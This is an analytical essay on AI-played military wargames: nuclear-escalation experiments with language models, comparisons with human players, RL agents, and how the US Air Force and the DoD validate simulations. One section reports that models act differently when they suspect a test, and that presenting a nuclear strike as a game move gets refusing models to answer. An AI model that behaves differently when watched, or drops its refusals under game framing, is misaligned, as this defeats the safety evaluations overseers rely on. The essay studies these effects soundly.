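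The second addition is retraining. The model should be open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and train it further. One copy would train on texts about de-escalation and ending wars. Another would train on the same amount of unrelated text as a control, because any extra training might change how a model plays. Each copy would play 100 runs in each of two conditions: self-set aims with free-form moves, and the coercive goal with a menu. That adds 400 runs, for 1,000 in total.

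| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Training text | Frequent nuclear use in all six conditions, and less after training on de-escalation |
| Objective | More nuclear use with the coercive goal, with or without a menu |
| Menu | More nuclear use with the menu, whatever the goal |

The main measure would be the share of runs in which either side uses a nuclear weapon. Comparing two goals would involve 200 runs for each, giving a margin of error of at most 10 percentage points. The menu comparison would have 300 runs on each side and a margin of 8 points. Comparing two single conditions, or the two retrained copies in one condition, would give a margin of 14 points. These margins are too wide to detect small effects but narrow enough to detect a change as large as the one League and Dawson saw.

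Someone has to interpret free-form moves, and a harsh or lenient adjudicator could create a false difference between them and menu choices. The team should therefore rewrite menu choices as ordinary prose, have the same adjudicator handle both kinds of move, and ask people who do not know which condition a move came from to classify it.

Even a clear result would hold only for this model in this crisis. League and Dawson stress that repeating a game with one model measures that model's bias very precisely but doesn't show that it is a bias. Showing that requires a comparison, for example with other models or people.

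### Comparisons with human players

Rivera and colleagues write that people in similar games tend to be more cautious about escalating than language models, but they rely on other studies for this comparison and had no human players of their own.

*Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared human experts with players simulated by language models in a two-move game about a crisis between the United States and China. The two groups agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. The models' aggressiveness depended on the set-up, including whether the model wrote out a discussion among the players or simply stated the team's decision. The simulated players also failed to reflect the backgrounds and preferences assigned to them, which is a serious defect in a game meant to show how a particular group of officials would act.

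In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six newer models the same briefings and menus of options that student groups in the United States had used in four simulations. The simulations covered the Arctic, the Middle East, tensions over Taiwan and a wildfire. The models made the same choice as the students in 25 to 54 per cent of cases in the first round and 16 to 33 per cent in the second.

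The second-round result is worse than it looks because the menus had three to six options, so a player choosing at random would match the students between 17 and 33 per cent of the time. Only one group of students played each country or organisation, so the study also has no measure of how often a second group would have agreed with the first.

Both students and models chose more severe actions in the second round. But the models tended to explain their choices in terms of stability and cooperation, with little adversarial reasoning. This counts against the idea that language models always default to coercive logic, though the reasons a model gives may not be the actual reasons for its choice.

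People may also behave differently when they play against a model. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) compared human and AI versions of the US National Security Council in a simulated conflict over Taiwan. American players acting as China were more willing to move aggressively against the AI council, which the report links to that council's tendency to minimise confrontation. The human council declined to defend two outlying islands by force, but it sent escorted ships through the Chinese blockade. One game with mostly American players is not enough to show how China would respond. In Payne's open-ended games, opponents similarly learned that they could safely pressure GPT-5.2.

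Panda and Reddie conclude that games between models provide data about models, not human conflict. League and Dawson accept this but think the models are worth studying because governments will probably use them as advisers. They therefore disagree mostly about what the games are for. Evidence that GPT-5.2 gambles before a deadline is useful to an official who might ask the model for advice, but it is almost no help in predicting what a foreign leader would do.

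### Players that suspect a simulation

A language model may notice that a crisis is not real. This could bias results in either direction, as *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) explains in its analysis of a security incident at Britain's AI Security Institute. A model may behave worse than it would in reality if it thinks its surroundings are simulated, because nothing seems to be at stake, or better if it thinks someone is testing its safety. Most of the models in that study considered, in a majority of runs, whether the internet services they had reached were simulated.

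Among these crisis games, the only direct test of whether models act differently when told the game is not real is an old one by Rivera and colleagues. In one of their prompt variations, they stated that the game was "purely a simulation" with no effect on human lives. The average escalation score did not change significantly for any of the three models. GPT-3.5 may have taken fewer severe actions, whereas a player who stopped taking the game seriously would be expected to take more.

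Later evidence comes from other fields. *SayDo* (2026), a safety test for models that control robots, looked in the models' written reasoning for signs that they suspected a test. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 per cent of the episodes in which it voiced this suspicion and in 39 per cent of the others. The suspicion may not have caused the difference, since an obviously dangerous task is easier to recognise as a test and easier to refuse.

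Presenting a decision as a game can also determine whether a model answers. Several of the nine models in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* refused when asked directly about launching a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the question was presented as a move in an academic game. A crisis game may therefore record choices that the same model would refuse to make if an official asked it directly. The proposed experiment could test this without extra runs by telling half the players in each condition that the crisis is simulated.

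### What carries over to agents trained by reinforcement learning

The objective also affects how trained agents behave, probably more strongly than it affects language models. An order to settle a dispute on one's own terms leaves out the harm of nuclear war, much as a reward for every destroyed missile site leaves out the operator's veto. A language model's training text at least describes that harm, whereas a trained agent takes it into account only if the designer has included it.

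An agent trained on a reward can also gamble before a deadline, as GPT-5.2 did. Suppose it earns 1 point for winning and nothing for losing, and on the last turn it has a 5 per cent chance of winning by conventional means and a 30 per cent chance with a nuclear strike. The strike raises its expected score by 0.25 points, so a well-trained agent will launch unless the penalty for launching exceeds 0.25. This behaviour was unexpected in GPT-5.2 and Payne had to explain it, but in the trained agent it follows directly from the reward.

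The explanation based on training text does not apply to agents that start from random play, because they were not trained on writing about deterrence. The effects of language, of added sentences about survival and of suspecting a test also do not apply unless the agent contains a language model. Passive play can look the same in language models and in these agents, but it needs different remedies. The MiniHedgemony agents became passive under penalties added during training, so the designers would have to change the reward and train them again. GPT-5.2 was passive without any such penalty, and a different scenario was enough to change its play.

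A trained agent could also help explain Payne's result. League and Dawson mention that other researchers have begun comparing language models with the best policies found by reinforcement learning. In Payne's game, this would mean training an agent rewarded only for winning under the territory rule. If it crossed the nuclear threshold in nearly every game, the rules alone would be enough to produce the 95 per cent. If it won without doing so, the explanation would have to lie in the language models or their prompts.

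## The US Air Force's AI wargames and the evidence needed for policy use

The US Air Force wants AI to play the forces in its wargames and the results to help decide which forces it builds. An implausible opponent does little damage in a research game, but a wrong conclusion about force design could affect what an air force buys for decades, so force design decisions need much stronger evidence. The Pentagon already has sensible rules for approving simulations, but they are hard to satisfy when the players are learning agents and the question is about a future war.

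### What the Air Force has asked for and tried

On 23 November 2025 Air Force Futures, the directorate that works on future concepts and forces, published a request for information, which asks companies what they could supply without any commitment to buy. The full text, reposted as the Department of the Air Force's *HAF/A5 Advanced Wargaming and Simulation Technologies for Integrated Force Design* (2026), describes a simulation with tens of thousands of entities, in which "every entity is represented as an autonomous agent". The Air Force wants to use reinforcement learning to build agents that simulate "realistic adversary behavior" and can play against people, teams or each other. Language models would help write orders and transcribe commanders' discussions. The stated goal is a system that "provides a winning force design".

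The simulations should run up to 10,000 times faster than real time, so a 30-day campaign would take just over four minutes. The 10,000 figure refers to speed, although Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Wants to Transform Its Wargames with AI* reported it as up to 10,000 simulations for every decision. The request does not specify how many runs an answer needs.

It also says little about how to check that the agents are realistic. Its passage on "physics-based validation" covers engagements and logistics, which simulations already approved by the services would compute. In their replies, companies must give examples of reinforcement learning for "adaptive opposition", but they are not asked for evidence that the opponents resemble a real adversary. Scale is another problem. Black's agents in Atlatl already struggled with twelve units a side, although they had far less training than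 an air force could pay for.

In an update of 14 April 2026, the Air Force said that it did not then intend to ask industry for proposals for such a system. But it has built its own platform, WarMatrix, and first used it in a wargame that ended on 27 March 2026. According to the U.S. Air Force's *USAF GE 26 showcases new AI-enabled WarMatrix wargaming capability*, more than 150 people took part over two weeks and played "more than six" moves of 24 hours each. The game gave the service's civilian and military heads insights into force design. The Air Force says that AI sped up the analysis while human judgment stayed central, and it does not mention agents playing either side. At 10,000 times real time, six days of war would take 52 seconds, so people could take part only if the simulation paused for them, which the request also envisages.

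Eliahu Niewood, the Department of the Air Force's director of studies and analysis, said on 30 November 2026 that the tools for exploring friendly plans "apply equally well on the 'red' side", meaning the simulated adversary, and that the Air Force definitely plans to use them for both (Losey, *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*, 2026). He suggested that AI "personas of commanders and operators" might help represent the fog of war, which wargamers do not really know how to include even for their own side. He also warned that adversaries may think differently, use technology differently and set different limits on it. The Air Force is working with intelligence agencies to understand these differences.

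The plan to use the same tools for both sides makes that warning harder to act on. If one method produces both sides' plans, red may be a copy of blue with different equipment. Any tactic the method tends to miss will then be absent from both sides, and the simulated war will contain fewer surprises than a real one. There is also little research to build on. The National Security Institute notes that AI as an adversary has received far less attention than AI as a decision aid.

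Marine Corps University, not the Air Force, is running a tournament scheduled for 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027, in which many people will play against one AI agent. It is open to military personnel, government civilians and defence contractors. *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* (Harper, 2026) reports that players will face an agent from the company Strategy Robot in games with drone swarms and carrier strike groups. The organisers say the agent uses game-theory techniques and adapts its strategy during play.

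The tournament could show how often the agent wins and, more usefully, whether any player finds a weakness that others can also exploit. It will not show that the agent fights as a particular country would, because the organisers present it as a strong opponent, not as a model of a real one. Prizes for the top performers will give players a reason to look for flaws in the simulator as well as good tactics.

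### The case for machine-played games

A large human wargame usually produces one course of events. If a plan has a 2 per cent chance of ending in disaster, there is only an 11 per cent chance that the disaster would occur in any of six human games, while 10,000 simulated games would give analysts about 200 examples to study. DefenseScoop's *Air Force aiming to turbocharge wargaming with AI* (2025) lists the usual complaints that human wargames are slow, expensive, hard to replicate and sometimes weak as analysis. The think tank CSIS argues in *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* that shorter games with AI would let designers play several times and collect more data than they get from "a single expensive game that is often too big to fail".

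Agents can also supply a wider range of opponents. A staff that struggles to find one good player for the Chinese side could train one agent that hoards missiles, another that uses them up on the first day and a third that avoids escalation. Language models can provide similar variety with less effort. *Snow Globe* (2025) describes an experiment in which six human players worked with AI agents that each had a set temperament.

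The third advantage is that a team can change one assumption and play again. If a plan works only when crews can repair a runway in six hours, a few hundred runs with slower crews will show this. Teams should also vary the starting conditions. CSIS complains that design teams spend countless hours choosing the worst terrain and the most frightening enemy, which biases every game towards war. A program could generate many starting points, including some from which war is unlikely.

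*The Base of Sand Problem* (Davis and Blumenthal, 1991) recommended something close to this last use long before neural networks could play wargames. It argued that the Pentagon should treat combat models less as "answer machines" and more as tools for exploring possibilities and recording what people know. Some simulations of that time could already replace their human players with "decision models". Using a model to explore requires less evidence of its accuracy than using it to get answers. If a simulated opponent finds a gap in a base's defences, engineers can inspect the base, but nobody can inspect a "winning force design" in the same way.

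### How a military simulation gets approved

The US Department of Defense's current rules are in *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024), an instruction that took effect on 17 September 2024. Any model or simulation that supports the department's decisions must go through verification and validation throughout its life, and an authority must accredit it "for a specific intended use". The statement of that use must describe the type of problem, how staff will apply the simulation and what kinds of output it will produce. For example, "comparing two basing plans by the number of aircraft able to take off after a week of missile attacks, using repeated runs" would come much closer to meeting this requirement than "force design", which would be far too vague.

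The instruction also requires a record of at least the software and data versions, the acceptance criteria, the data sources, the tests and their results, the known limitations and assumptions, and the name of whoever made the decision. The required effort depends on the importance of the decision and the risk of getting it wrong. The Pentagon has a separate manual, *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024), for simulations that support weapons testing.

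Each service has the final say on whether a simulation represents its own forces accurately, but the Defense Intelligence Agency has the final say on foreign forces and capabilities. Neither the Air Force nor the company that trained an Air Force agent can therefore decide whether it represents a Chinese commander well enough.

The rules address some of Davis and Blumenthal's criticisms. In 1991 they called the Pentagon's use of combat models "fatally flawed" and wrote that many models rested on a "base of sand", because few people tested them well and no vigorous science of war supported them. Both men had built and used such models themselves. They thought that even the word "validation" suggested too much certainty, and that the office sponsoring a study should judge whether a model suited it. They expected central accreditation to cause "bureaucratic mischief". The 2024 instruction follows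 their approach by tying approval to a particular use.

Paperwork does not supply the missing science, however, and complaints about that gap were already old in 1991. The Dupuy Institute's *Wargaming Multi-Domain Battle* (2017) cites an analyst writing for RAND in 1975 who wanted to move a large share of talent from building models to collecting evidence. The institute's blog later acknowledged a 2018 article by three military analysts that was partly a rebuttal.

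### Why policy questions strain the rules

A team can validate only parts of a simulation of a war that has not happened. Engineers can measure how long it takes to fill a runway crater, and flight tests like those of the X-62A can check how an aircraft handles. But a policy conclusion depends on many such parts. If it relies on ten independent assumptions, each with a 90 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 35 per cent.

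An opponent's aims are harder to check than its equipment. Intelligence agencies can count missiles, but they cannot measure how many a foreign leader would fire to shut down one airfield, or which losses would make that leader give up. A designer still has to assign values to both to write the opponent's reward function. Expert ratings like those given to Toubman's opponents are a weak substitute for measurement, because nobody has seen a foreign leadership fight the war being simulated. The choice of aims can decide the result, as may have happened when adding one goal turned a peaceful crisis game between language models into a nuclear one.

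Learning agents also change when they are retrained. Even with the same code and reward, a retrained agent has a different network and may fight differently, so under the Pentagon's rules it is a new version. Language models change when their suppliers update them. Jensen and colleagues also cite a study in which rewording a crisis prompt, or just running it again, changed the models' decisions.

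Approving the training recipe (the simulator, reward function, algorithm and practice opponents) after testing a sample of the agents it produces would be faster and more practical than approving every new agent from scratch. The sample has to be reasonably large. If all 20 agents in a sample support a conclusion, up to 14 per cent of all the agents from that recipe could still contradict it, at 95 per cent confidence. Any change to the recipe would require a new sample.

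### Human wargames have many of the same faults

Supporters of AI wargames can fairly reply that human games would also fail a strict test. CNAS, another Washington think tank, argues in *The DOD Needs a Joint Wargaming Center* (2022) that many wargame reports rest on bad data and reflect institutional and personal bias. Gordon's *Pentagon Needs to Do Better Job of Tracking Wargames, Report Finds* (2023) reports the designers' own warning that players' limited time and knowledge restrict what a game can teach.

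The fullest evidence is in GAO's *Defense Analysis* (2023), for which auditors watched the Navy's logistics game. Officials told them that a designer can steer a game towards a predetermined result. One military command suspected that an aerospace contractor had used a wargame to promote systems it was selling. Several organisations could not find enough qualified people to play the adversary. Most sponsors do not have to put their results in the shared repository, so other teams often cannot check or build on them. GAO's latest list shows seven of its ten recommendations still open, including the one on sharing data. The Navy, Air Force and Space Force have acted on the recommendations about training and qualifications for wargamers.

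These faults are a good reason to hold human and AI games to the same standard, but not to lower that standard. Officials also told GAO that no single wargame should justify a major decision. The same caution applies to a thousand runs by one agent. They produce a percentage with a small margin of error, but a biased agent repeats the same mistake in every run, whereas successive human players may have different biases. However, a team can retrain the agent with the suspected bias removed and see what changes, which it cannot do with a human player.

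An essay in War on the Rocks (2026) called games between language models a "category error", arguing that they reveal little about people. This objection is persuasive when the games are used to predict how leaders would behave in a nuclear crisis. It matters less when they are used to compare how well two airfield layouts survive a missile attack, because the outcome depends largely on physics and the search for the best attack is useful in itself.

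### Why 10,000 runs can be worth only 17

Suppose the Air Force wants to know whether to spread a wing of fighters over eight small airfields instead of two large bases. A trained agent plays the attacker. Each run simulates the first week of a missile campaign twice, once against each plan, and records the difference in the percentage of aircraft still able to take off. Suppose also that dispersal raises this percentage by an average of 4 points across all the agents the training recipe could produce.

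Luck within each run, such as where missiles land, gives the result a standard deviation of 20 points. The agents differ as well. Training begins from random numbers, set by a "seed", and each seed leads to a somewhat different style of attack. Suppose this makes the average gain vary from agent to agent with a standard deviation of 5 points. With *k* agents and *n* runs for each, the standard error of the overall average is

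√( 5²/k + 20²/(k × n) )

For one agent and 10,000 runs, the second term is only 0.04, but the first is still 25, so the standard error is 5 points. An analyst who treats the runs as independent would leave out the first term, get a standard error of 0.2 points, and report a margin of error of 0.4 points when the true margin is about 10. In roughly one case out of five, dispersal would do harm against the agent used, and the study would report the wrong answer with that small margin of error.

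If every run used a newly trained agent, each result would have a variance of 25 + 400 = 425. Dividing 425 by the variance of a study's average gives the number of independent runs that would be as informative as the study.

| Agents | Runs per agent | Total runs | Standard error | Equivalent independent runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 5.0 | 17 |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 1.3 | 258 |
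| 20 | 500 | 10,000 | 1.1 | 329 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.5 | 1,466 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.2 | 10,000 |

An average over 1,000 runs spread across 20 agents therefore has about one-fifteenth the variance of an average over 10,000 runs of one agent. The figures of 5 and 20 points are invented, but a team can estimate the real ones by training several agents and comparing their averages. The same arithmetic applies to a language model that plays 10,000 games, but training 20 new versions of it would be expensive.

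All 10,000 agents in the last row of the table share one simulator and one reward function, so if the simulated repair crews work twice as fast as real ones, every run contains the error. The Department of Defense instruction distinguishes uncertainty due to "inherent variability" from uncertainty due to "lack of knowledge", and more runs help with only the first kind. The instruction treats methods for measuring both as a supplement to the evidence for approval, not as part of the minimum record.

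### A validation plan for one claim

To test the basing claim properly, the team would first write down the claim, "After a week of missile attacks, dispersal leaves more aircraft able to take off," and the result that would count against it. It would then vary the assumptions it is unsure about.

| What varies | Settings |
|---|---|
| Attacker's reward | aircraft destroyed; the same minus a cost for each missile; aircraft unable to take off |
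| Type of opponent | free to attack anything; bound by its published doctrine; keeps half its missiles in reserve |
| Missile accuracy | low or high estimate |
| Runway repair | fast or slow |

These settings combine into 36 conditions. With 20 training seeds in each, the team needs 720 attackers, and 100 runs for each attacker makes 72,000 runs. Every attacker should train against a defender that is also learning, so that poor play by the defender doesn't make either basing plan look bad.

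The Air Force's speed of 10,000 times real time would be valuable here, mainly for training. At that speed, a simulated week of war takes about a minute, and 1,000 processors could finish the 72,000 runs in under three hours. If each attacker needs 100,000 simulated weeks of practice, the same processors would take 50 days to train them all.

Under the earlier assumptions, each condition has a margin of error of about 2.5 points. The claim passes in a condition if the average gain exceeds that margin. If dispersal made no difference, about one condition in 36 would pass by chance. Suppose the results are as follows, with six conditions in each cell.

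| Attacker's reward | Claim survives, low accuracy | Claim survives, high accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft destroyed | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Aircraft destroyed, minus missile costs | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Aircraft unable to take off | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

The claim holds in 27 of 36 conditions, or 75 per cent. This share depends on which conditions the team chose, so it is not the probability that dispersal works. Adding two more reward functions that behave like the first would have raised it to 85 per cent without teaching the team anything new about the adversary. The table is more useful than the percentage because it shows that dispersal protects aircraft from an attacker who hunts for them, but fails against one with accurate missiles who aims to keep them on the ground, perhaps by hitting runways and fuel at small airfields with few repair crews. Before trusting either finding, the team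 should watch recordings of the most successful attacks to check whether they exploit flaws in the simulator.

The team could partly check the simulator against two historical cases. In June 1967 Israel destroyed most of Egypt's air force, largely on the ground. In February 2022 Ukraine dispersed many of its aircraft before Russia's first missile strikes, and most of its air force survived the opening days. The team could enter the forces and airfields of each case, train new agents and compare the simulated losses with the real ones. A match would not count as a success if the team had adjusted the simulator to produce it. A mismatch could reveal a bad simulator, but matching two cases would be only weak evidence of a good one, especially as the Israeli attack used aircraft and not missiles. Agents built on language models are a poor choice for this test because their training data probably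 includes accounts of how both wars went.

Human players provide a different check by looking for attacks that the agents missed. If each team of players independently has a 10 per cent chance of finding a particular attack, the chance that at least one team finds it is 47 per cent with six teams and 88 per cent with 20. Any attack that works should be included in the next agents' training, and the 36 conditions should then be repeated. Some of the players should be specialists on the adversary, who can also explain which attacks its commanders would be unlikely to choose and why. The Marine Corps tournament could supply plenty of skilled opponents for this test, though not necessarily specialists on the adversary.

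The last step is to set out the evidence so that an outsider can challenge it. Safety-critical industries have long done this with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, which its makers maintain during development and after the system enters service. For the basing study, the argument would link the reward functions to the recommendation, with evidence for each step. An auditor could then check whether the three rewards cover the adversary's likely aims, whether the winning attacks depend on faults in the simulator, and whether officials are still using the result for the question it was meant to answer. The Air Force's request calls for "full audit logging" of adjudication. Such logs record what happened in a game, but the safety case would also have to explain why the agents' choices are relevant to a real war.

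From these results, the sponsor could tell a budget committee that the success of dispersal depends mostly on how accurate the adversary's missiles are and what the adversary's commanders would target, but not that dispersal works. The Defense Intelligence Agency may be able to narrow the estimate of missile accuracy. If the commanders' choice of targets remains unknown, the Air Force could test whether adding repair crews at the small airfields lets the plan succeed in the six conditions where it always failed, before paying for any new airfields.
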